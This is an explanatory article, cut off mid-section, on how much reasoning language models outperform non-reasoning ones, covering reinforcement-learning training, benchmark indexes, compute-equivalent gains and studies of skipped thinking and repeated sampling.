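# The capability gap between reasoning and non-reasoning language models

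## What reasoning models are and how they can be compared with other models

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of working before its answer. A non-reasoning model answers without that stage, though it may still explain its steps in the answer. Developers often call the working before the answer "thinking", and the tokens that make it up are reasoning tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that language models read and generate. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published a paper on how it had trained the model.

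Reasoning models score higher than non-reasoning ones on many tests of mathematics, science and programming. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the reasoning itself, because companies usually change other things when they release a reasoning model. The line between the two kinds of model has also become less clear since 2025.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then make it useful to people through post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using human judgements of sample answers. Both stages happen before anyone uses the finished model. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explained in early 2025 that reasoning models can also improve performance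 by using more computation when they answer.

The simplest way to get a model to do more work on a question is to ask for it in the prompt. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* (2025), traces the idea to a paper that found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved a model's output. But with models such as the original GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, longer chains of reasoning brought sharply diminishing returns.

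To train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, the developer gives it problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics questions or programming tasks that come with tests. The model generates attempts, each with a chain of working and a final answer. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy gradient method, a standard reinforcement learning technique, then adjusts the model's weights to make the token sequences that earned a reward more probable. Training thus pushes up the average reward over the model's own attempts.

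According to Epoch AI, R1's training rewarded only the final answer, not the intermediate steps. Models trained this way still came to write long chains of reasoning, and their answers improved as the chains grew longer. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning phase of R1, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. The method depends on being able to check answers quickly and cheaply. A computer can test a program in moments, but judging a video edit requires slow and expensive feedback, so there is less reason to expect large gains in video editing.

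A reasoning model therefore differs from the model it was trained from in both its weights and the computation it uses on each question. A gap in scores between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one combines the effects of both differences. To separate them, a researcher would want four scores, from testing the model before and after reasoning training, each time with short answers and with long chains of working. Most published comparisons include only two of these, the original model with short answers and the reasoning model with long chains. Even all four scores would not fully separate the effects. Experience with prompting suggests that extra tokens help little without the training and a great deal with it, in which case part of the gain comes from the combination.

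### An altered Monty Hall question

*State of AI* (2025), a report by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates the difference with an example based on the Monty Hall problem. In this game-show puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door from the other two and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and the prize is then behind the remaining door.

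In the altered version, the contestant picks door 1 and the host, without opening any door, asks whether they would like door 2 instead. Each door still has a one-in-three chance of hiding the prize, so switching does not improve the odds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, used about 185 tokens and 4 seconds and recommended switching, as if the question were the familiar one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, used about 1,967 tokens and 21 seconds and answered correctly. Its working included the fact that the host had not revealed a losing door.

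The example illustrates how extra working can catch a mistake, but not how often it does. It shows one answer from each model to a single prompt, and the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning. The prompt's wording also makes a particular error likely, which helps the demonstration but makes the prompt unrepresentative of what people ask.

### Three kinds of comparison

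Measuring the gap requires deciding what to hold constant. The loosest comparison is between the best reasoning model and the best non-reasoning model at a given date. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini highest overall, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 highest among non-reasoning models, just ahead of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This comparison tells buyers how much performance they give up by choosing a model that answers directly. Artificial Analysis still considered such models the best option for many tasks where cost and speed matter. But the comparison is weak evidence about what causes the gap, because o3 and DeepSeek-V3 also reflect every difference between OpenAI and DeepSeek in data, computing power and technique. The gap can also widen if the leading companies put their best work into reasoning models and invest too little in the others, which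 has little to do with the value of reasoning.

A closer comparison is between a reasoning model and its likely predecessor from the same company, and the standard example is OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that o1-preview led by 43 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and by 22 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. On problems from the programming site Codeforces, o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o the 11th. Comparing models from the same company removes much of the noise, but companies seldom disclose how much two successive models share, and the newer model may also benefit from newer data or other improvements in post-training. The same article reports that o4-mini gained more than 3 points on a hard test of expert knowledge when it had tools,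 so giving tools such as a calculator or a search engine only to the reasoning model would make the effect of reasoning look larger than it is.

The most tightly controlled comparison uses a hybrid model, which lets users switch its reasoning stage on or off. The two settings share the same company, pre-training and weights, and differ mainly in reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 71 with reasoning and 55 without on Artificial Analysis's composite index, but used many times more tokens with reasoning on.

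Comparing a model with reasoning switched on and off has a limitation, however, because the weights have been through reasoning training in both settings. The comparison measures the value of the extra computation from reasoning tokens in a model already trained to use it. Any effect of that training on the model's direct answers is in both scores and cancels out.

A model can also do worse without reasoning for unrelated reasons. Anthropic warns in its developer guide, *Thinking*, that Claude Opus 5 with thinking disabled can occasionally write a tool call (an instruction to an outside program) as plain text. Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also asked for output in JSON format. A test of tool use would count either as a failure, which would widen the measured gap. Differences in reasoning effort can affect the comparison. This setting influences how many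 tokens a model spends on a task, and on Claude models it governs the whole response, including the answer. Haiku 5.5 accepts requests without thinking only at high effort or below, so a tester who compares it at maximum effort with thinking and at high effort without has changed both effort and thinking.

### Why the labels blur

All three comparisons require telling reasoning models from non-reasoning ones. This was fairly easy in early 2025, when Artificial Analysis found that models fell into two distinct groups by the number of tokens they used. It has become harder, partly because developers now train non-reasoning models on the output of reasoning models. When a reasoning model reaches a correct answer, another model can learn from the steps it took. Epoch AI suspected that xAI had trained Grok 3 this way because the non-reasoning version performed well on the 2025 AIME. DeepSeek disclosed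 the practice in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, which describes transferring reasoning ability from an R1-series model during post-training.

Developers call this distillation. In explaining its measures against outsiders who distil its models, Anthropic says the resulting systems "can inherit capabilities they wouldn't otherwise have". If so, a distilled non-reasoning model's score already includes some of the benefit of reasoning training, so a small gap between it and a reasoning model does not mean that the training adds little.

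Like a model's name, its settings don't reliably show whether it reasoned. If a developer sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget to zero, the model returns no separate working, but Google Cloud cautions in *Thinking* that "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output. On a hard mathematics problem, a tester could then be comparing working in a separate stage with working in the answer. Gemini 3 Flash has no setting that turns reasoning off completely. Google says in *Gemini thinking* that at the "minimal" level the model probably will not reason but still can, so the score of 55 "without reasoning" should be treated with some care.

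Adaptive models reason on some requests and not on others. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the company's current models work this way, with the model deciding "for itself whether to think and how much". Claude Opus 4.8, for example, answers simple lookups directly and reasons through harder problems, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026). Google's Gemini models also adjust the amount of reasoning to the request by default. An adaptive model's score "with reasoning" is therefore an average over questions on which it reasoned at length, a little or not at all. On an easy test, the model may reason very little even with reasoning turned on, and the gap between its scores with and without reasoning will then be close to zero, however much reasoning helps on harder questions.

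Default settings also differ between models, which makes published scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 does not reason unless the developer asks it to, according to Microsoft's programming reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, whereas OpenAI's earlier reasoning models defaulted to medium effort and had no off setting. Thinking is also off by default in Claude Opus 4.8, but on by default in Claude 5 and later models. A score published for "GPT-5.1" without an effort level could therefore have been obtained with or without reasoning.

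Google's newest models, Carbon and Argon, differ in how much they reason. Carbon has been generally available since November 10, 2026, and Real Python's programming tutorial *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* describes it as "Argon with more thinking". The two models have the same context window, tools and price per token.

### Which current models can still run without reasoning

By late November 2026, developers could no longer switch reasoning off in the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table below draws on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Google's guide, which predates Gemini 4. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a weaker source, a software directory listing (TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, 2026).

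| Models | Can developers switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the working at the start of a response, and only at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly: the "minimal" level usually has this effect, without a guarantee |

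The option to turn reasoning off has been disappearing within product lines. Claude Opus 4.8 could run without thinking at any effort level, Opus 5 could do so only at high effort or below, and Opus 5.5 cannot do so at all. OpenAI offered the setting on GPT-6 Sol and dropped it from GPT-6.1 Sol. As a result, the on/off comparison, which controls for the most other factors, now works mainly on smaller and cheaper models, and a gap found there may not hold for the strongest ones. Testers can compare low effort with high effort on the strongest models, and OpenAI tells developers who used to run without reasoning to choose "low" on GPT-6 Astra. But a model at low effort may still reason, so this comparison can miss part of the gap.

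## Composite scores of successive models

No single test suits every language model, so researchers combine results from many tests into composite scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis both cover several years of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models lead on both indexes, but the size of the lead depends a good deal on the models compared and on how each organisation classifies and tests them.

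### Epoch's trend lines

Epoch AI scales the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A 20-point difference therefore represents the progress between those two models, which were released a little under 14 months apart.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the index scores of reasoning models that set a record for their class on release, and another to those of non-reasoning models that did the same. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3, about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. By February 27, 2025, where the non-reasoning line ends, the gap had grown to 8.3 points (143.82 against 135.55).

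The score gap between the leading reasoning and non-reasoning models has not widened in the same way. The table below compares the top model of each type on four dates.

| Date | Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 6.6 |
| December 17, 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | 7.5 |
| February 27, 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 5.0 |
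| July 12, 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Kimi K2, 140.6 | 6.9 |

The July 2025 row is less certain than the others. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a strong non-reasoning model, but a hybrid model with reasoning switched off might have scored higher, which would narrow the gap.

The gap fluctuated between these dates without a clear trend. The lines diverge more steadily because 11 of the 13 models used for the reasoning line came out after February 2025, so later progress largely determines its slope. GPT-4.5, the last model used for the non-reasoning line, also scored two points above it. Epoch gives each line a 90% prediction interval, the range in which it expects the next record-setting model to fall. The two intervals overlapped until mid-February 2025.

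The reasoning line has kept rising since then. Epoch projected a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch's newsletter of November 11 gave it a score of 174, about six points above the projection and near the top of the interval. The comparison is slightly imprecise because scores shift when Epoch refits the index. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 152.0 in an earlier table and 153.3 in September 2026.

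Some of the rise comes from using more computation to answer rather than from a better model. Five of the 13 models on the reasoning line are "pro" versions of OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes one of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses parallel computation when it answers. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7.

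### The gap after February 2025

The two lines cannot show whether the gap has lasted, because of the way Epoch sorts models. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model up to and including GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counts every later model as reasoning. That puts GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 in the reasoning class, although both answer directly.

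These models scored too low to set records among reasoning models, so the rule does not distort the reasoning line, but it does end the non-reasoning line early. At 6 points a year, the non-reasoning line would have reached about 138 in July 2025. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, so non-reasoning models may have been improving faster than that, although Kimi K2's 90% interval (137.4 to 142.4) just includes 138.

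Pairs of related models from the same table are more useful for the later period. The table below gives their scores, with 90% intervals in brackets. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 (124.1–130.7) | o1-preview, September 2024: 135.8 (132.2–139.3) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
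| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 (124.3–136.9) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 (131.1–139.1) | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2, July 2025: 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |

The Qwen3 pair is the best evidence that the gap persisted after Epoch's non-reasoning line ends. Both are Alibaba models of the same size, with the same release date in Epoch's table, and their intervals do not overlap. Their 5.7-point gap is close to the gap between DeepSeek's models half a year earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking had four more months of development than Kimi K2, so its lead may come partly from other improvements. Google's pair is an exception, with a gap so small that it could easily be noise.

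A company can also narrow the gap by updating its non-reasoning model. DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 scored 137.1, 2.6 points behind the original R1. Training on the output of reasoning models may have helped. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May, the gap grew to 4.9 points.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, both from spring 2026, are much further apart. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 (156.4–161.5) and GPT-5.5 Instant 143.6 (141.6–146.2), a difference of 15.1 points. This difference cannot be used to estimate what reasoning adds, because the two models are not a matched pair. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats Instant as a separate model and compares it mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI deploys Instant at low reasoning effort, so it is not strictly a non-reasoning model. Even at extra-high effort, Instant did worse than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity,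 OpenAI attributes the difference to Instant's poor performance on long tasks.

### Whether reasoning models sped up progress

Reasoning models could have raised scores once and left the pace of progress unchanged, or they could have raised the pace as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, examines this with four measures:

- the ECI;
- the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time (Epoch used its logarithm);
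- an index that Epoch built from several sets of mathematics problems;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine mathematics problems of different difficulty. The method estimates the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)). Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the result into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. This lets models be compared on one scale even if they did not all answer the same questions.

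Epoch then fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the early releases, measured its error on later ones, then added one more release to the fit and repeated the process. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months.

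Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. These lines showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. On any one measure, however, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

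WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working with as few attempts as WeirdML allows and without tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

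According to Epoch, developers began to use more computation at answer time, relied more on reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning tokens within the same few months. Because these changes coincided, a trend line cannot show whether reasoning tokens caused the acceleration.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, seems at first to place the acceleration too early for reasoning models to explain it. Epoch took the best ECI score of any model at each date and fitted a line with one bend. The best fit put the bend on April 8, 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That was five months before the release of o1-preview, and the whole 90% interval, from March 2023 to August 2024, also precedes it.

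But Epoch required the two parts of the line to meet at the bend, so the fit could not represent a sudden jump. A jump in September 2024 would make the bend appear earlier. The separate trend lines from September 2026 show this effect. When extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. The April date is therefore compatible with an acceleration that began with reasoning models.

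### The changing Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on models and publishes a weighted average of the results as an index. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it wrote that reasoning models "now decisively lead" the index. The median reasoning model needed up to 10 times as many tokens as the median non-reasoning model to complete the tests.

In Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025), representative reasoning models averaged about 77 million output tokens and non-reasoning models about 14 million, a ratio of 5.5. This does not show that the ratio fell, because the earlier figure compares medians on seven tests and the later one compares averages on ten. The firm still found the two categories helpful but said the "lines are blurring". By February 2026, reasoning models also differed widely in token use. On the same version of the index, Claude Sonnet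 4.5 with reasoning used 25 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 used 58 million and GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort used 130 million.

In early 2025 the index consisted of questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. It now consists mostly of agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The table below draws on the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's quarterly reports and the June 2026 announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026).

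| Version | Introduced | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | February 2025 | Seven sets of questions and coding problems |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Ten tests, including two of agent tasks |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Ten tests; an "agents" category with 25% of the weight; three older knowledge, coding and mathematics tests removed |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Three tests of agent tasks with half the weight |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Nine tests; five of agent tasks with 60% of the weight |

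In version 5.0.1, the agent tasks include multi-week business projects, office workflows across several applications, changes to open-source software, and general and scientific work in a computer terminal. The remaining 40% consists of questions about long PDF documents, research-level physics and factual knowledge, as well as expert questions across many subjects.

A change in score between versions therefore doesn't measure progress. GPT-5 led version 3.0 with 68, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0. Gaps between models can't be compared across versions either. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 71, mentioned earlier, must predate version 4.0, because leading models scored only in the low 50s on that version. Its 16-point gap is thus not comparable with gaps on later versions.

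The change in content probably affects the gap too. A model that answers a mathematics question directly has little chance to correct a mistake. In a terminal, it can run a program, read the error message and try again, even without a separate reasoning stage. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026) fit this explanation. The model scored 13% with reasoning and about 3% without on research-level physics problems, and 46% with reasoning and 49% without on terminal tasks. Two tests of one model are weak evidence, but they show that an average can hide gaps that differ in size and direction.

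### Different settings for the two classes

Artificial Analysis tests the two classes under slightly different conditions. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. It also limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens, while reasoning models may use as many as their developer allows.

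The token limit makes sense for models that normally give short answers, but it may cut off a model that works through a hard problem in its answer. For Opus 4.6, the maximum is 128,000 tokens, almost eight times the limit. If Artificial Analysis applied the same rules to that model, part of the difference between the two settings could come from the limit rather than reasoning.

### Scores with reasoning on and off

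Opus 4.6 has scores with and without reasoning on version 4.0 of the index. It scored 53 with adaptive reasoning at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026). It scored 46 without reasoning at high effort, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort)* (2026), which republished Artificial Analysis' data of April 10, 2026. The 7-point gap also includes the difference in effort, and the source for the lower score is weaker.

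Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar gap on the same version. It scored 43 with reasoning, according to Artificial Analysis, and 37 without, according to Dataconomy's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Non-reasoning)* (2026). Opus 4.6 without reasoning scored 3 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 was only four months older, but it also belonged to a cheaper product line.

Among models in a similar price range to Opus 4.6, the median score was 22 for non-reasoning models and 31 for reasoning models, according to Dataconomy. Artificial Analysis compares reasoning models with models of both classes (*Claude Opus 4.6*), so the median of 31 may include some non-reasoning models. If so, the 9-point difference understates the gap between the two groups. The medians also mix models from different companies.

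Artificial Analysis lists no version 5 score for either setting of Opus 4.6, so the model's 7-point gap applies only to the older mix of tests. The firm still evaluates some newer models with and without reasoning, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it added at high effort and in a non-reasoning setting around the start of November 2026.

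## What the gap is worth in compute

The index scores do not show how much a lead of 5 or 7 points is worth. One way to measure this is to estimate how much more pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to reach the same score. Another is to give both kinds of model the same number of tokens or attempts and see how much of the lead remains.

### How Epoch converts scores into compute

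In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a factor it calls the compute-equivalent gain. The method relies on the well-established finding that models pre-trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. Epoch estimates that reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to the compute of the models in the analysis.

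The calculation has three steps:

1. Collect the scores and training compute of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, on one benchmark. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from pre-training compute.
2. Take a reasoning model from the same company and find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches its score.
3. Divide that amount by the compute that went into the non-reasoning counterpart.

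An S-shaped curve of this kind has the form *S*(*C*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) · σ(*k*(log₁₀ *C* − *m*)), where *C* is compute, *L* is the lowest score on the curve, *U* is the highest, *k* is the slope, *m* sets the curve's midpoint and σ is the logistic function.

In an invented example, a multiple-choice test with four options has a floor of 25% from guessing and a ceiling of 100%, and the slope is 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute. The non-reasoning model scores 50%, which is one third of the way from floor to ceiling, or odds of 1 to 2. The reasoning model scores 75%, which is two thirds of the way, or odds of 2 to 1. The odds are four times as high, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 0.924 tenfold increases, and 10 to the power 0.924 is about 8.4. If the non-reasoning model lies on the curve, it would need about 8.4 times as much pre-training compute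 to match the reasoning model's score.

The estimated gain is sensitive to the curve. With a slope of 1 instead of 1.5, the same two scores give a gain of 24. Scores near the ceiling also inflate the estimate. If the reasoning model had scored 90%, the gain at the original slope would be 51. A very large gain may not correspond to a model that could be built, because there is not enough data for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, as Epoch points out.

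### A gain of about ten times

Epoch found that o1 at high effort had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation on two sets of competition math problems and with other OpenAI reasoning models, including o3. The comparison of o3 with GPT-4o is the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

For Anthropic's models, Epoch had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The results were broadly similar to those for OpenAI's models, with gains between 1 (no benefit) and 100 and a central estimate of around 10. Gains also varied by subject. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on the mock AIME mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond.

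Epoch thinks a gain of this size is plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer architecture, at least on these benchmarks. The estimate covers only two companies because Epoch had too few data points to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

### Training and longer thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch could split the gain into a part from training and a part from longer thinking. The training part is the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. Dividing the full gain by the training part gives the part from longer thinking. The two parts were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

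The part of the gain that Epoch assigns to training includes some extra computation at answer time, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied the newer model's output by another 10 to 20. Larger thinking budgets also tended to produce larger gains, so the share assigned to training depends on the budget the tester chooses.

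Epoch calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious". It had little data, and some of the test questions may have been in the models' training data. The paired models may not share a base model, in which case the gain includes improvements unrelated to reasoning. Progress in pre-training methods could instead make the estimates too low. If newer models in a family used better methods as well as more compute, the curve attributes both effects to compute and rises too steeply, so matching the reasoning model's score seems to require less extra compute than it really would. Epoch still regards the estimates as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on some benchmarks.

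The compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the compute used to answer questions. A model is pre-trained once, but a reasoning model generates extra tokens for every question. For many uses, a fairer comparison would let the non-reasoning model use the same number of tokens.

### One model with its thinking stage skipped

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with and without its thinking stage. DeepSeek had made the model by training Alibaba's Qwen on R1's output. To skip the thinking, the researchers filled in that stage with a short sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to writing its solution.

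With no limit on tokens, skipping the thinking made little difference to the model's results on two sets of theorem-proving problems and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On five sets of mathematics and coding problems, the model did worse without thinking when it had only one attempt at each problem. The difference shrank with more attempts and disappeared by the largest number tested, which was 16 or 64 depending on the test.

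The next test capped the number of tokens, and a model that reached the cap had to give its final answer at once. At 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with thinking. Below roughly 3,000 tokens, skipping thinking generally gave better results. At about 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on single attempts, but skipping it was better with two or more attempts. On coding problems, however, thinking was better on single attempts even with a small budget, probably because skipping it saved few tokens.

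With a low cap, a model that thinks first may run out of tokens before it has worked out an answer. The result at 700 tokens shows that the model uses a very small budget badly when it thinks, but it isn't evidence that thinking adds little when the model has enough tokens to finish.

Results with many attempts also need careful interpretation, because a user has to know which attempt is right. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, the model produced at least one correct answer on 53.7% of problems without thinking and 40.0% with it. When Ma and colleagues chose one answer by a vote weighted by the model's confidence, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. The advantage of skipping thinking is more useful in theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean can identify a correct attempt. Parallel attempts without thinking matched the accuracy of full thinking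 on these tasks with about a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the delay.

Later work broadly supports the finding for easy questions. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking helps notably only on hard problems, and that skipping it on simple ones can improve accuracy and use less compute. But skipping the thinking stage, like setting a thinking budget to zero, may not remove all the reasoning. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) found that models can recover reasoning steps after a prompt suppresses the thinking stage. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes models that reason even when told to answer directly.

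### Many attempts by the base model

If repeated attempts can substitute for thinking, they might also substitute for reasoning training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts, and in most tests the same limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. They did not equalise the number of tokens the models used.

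They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. They estimated it by sampling *n* attempts, counting the *c* correct ones and calculating 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. Small differences in reliability matter much less when *k* is large. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of about 99%.

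The table below gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B at successive stages of training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. Yue and colleagues trained the model on mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
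| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the base model far more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it did not increase the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, including all 19 that a trained version solved. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new reasoning abilities.

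They also claim that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but the evidence for this is less consistent. On Omni-MATH the drop was 5.2 points by step 450, but on MATH500 it was under one point. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, three produced models that slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out Omni-MATH problems.

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, especially over hundreds of attempts. The researchers checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning in most cases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly.

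Distillation did extend what a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved substantially more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. It had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning starts from attempts the model can already produce. Many published reasoning models combine both kinds of training, so the limit found for reinforcement learning alone may not apply to them.

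The reinforcement learning experiments used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers left open whether more training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

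Even if the claim about the limit is right, the gap remains large for anyone who needs one good answer. Sampling the base model 256 times takes a lot of compute and is useful only if there is a way to identify the correct attempt.

### Puzzles of increasing difficulty

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, examined how the gap changes with difficulty. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It measured pass@k at the same total number of tokens, so the non-reasoning models could make more attempts.

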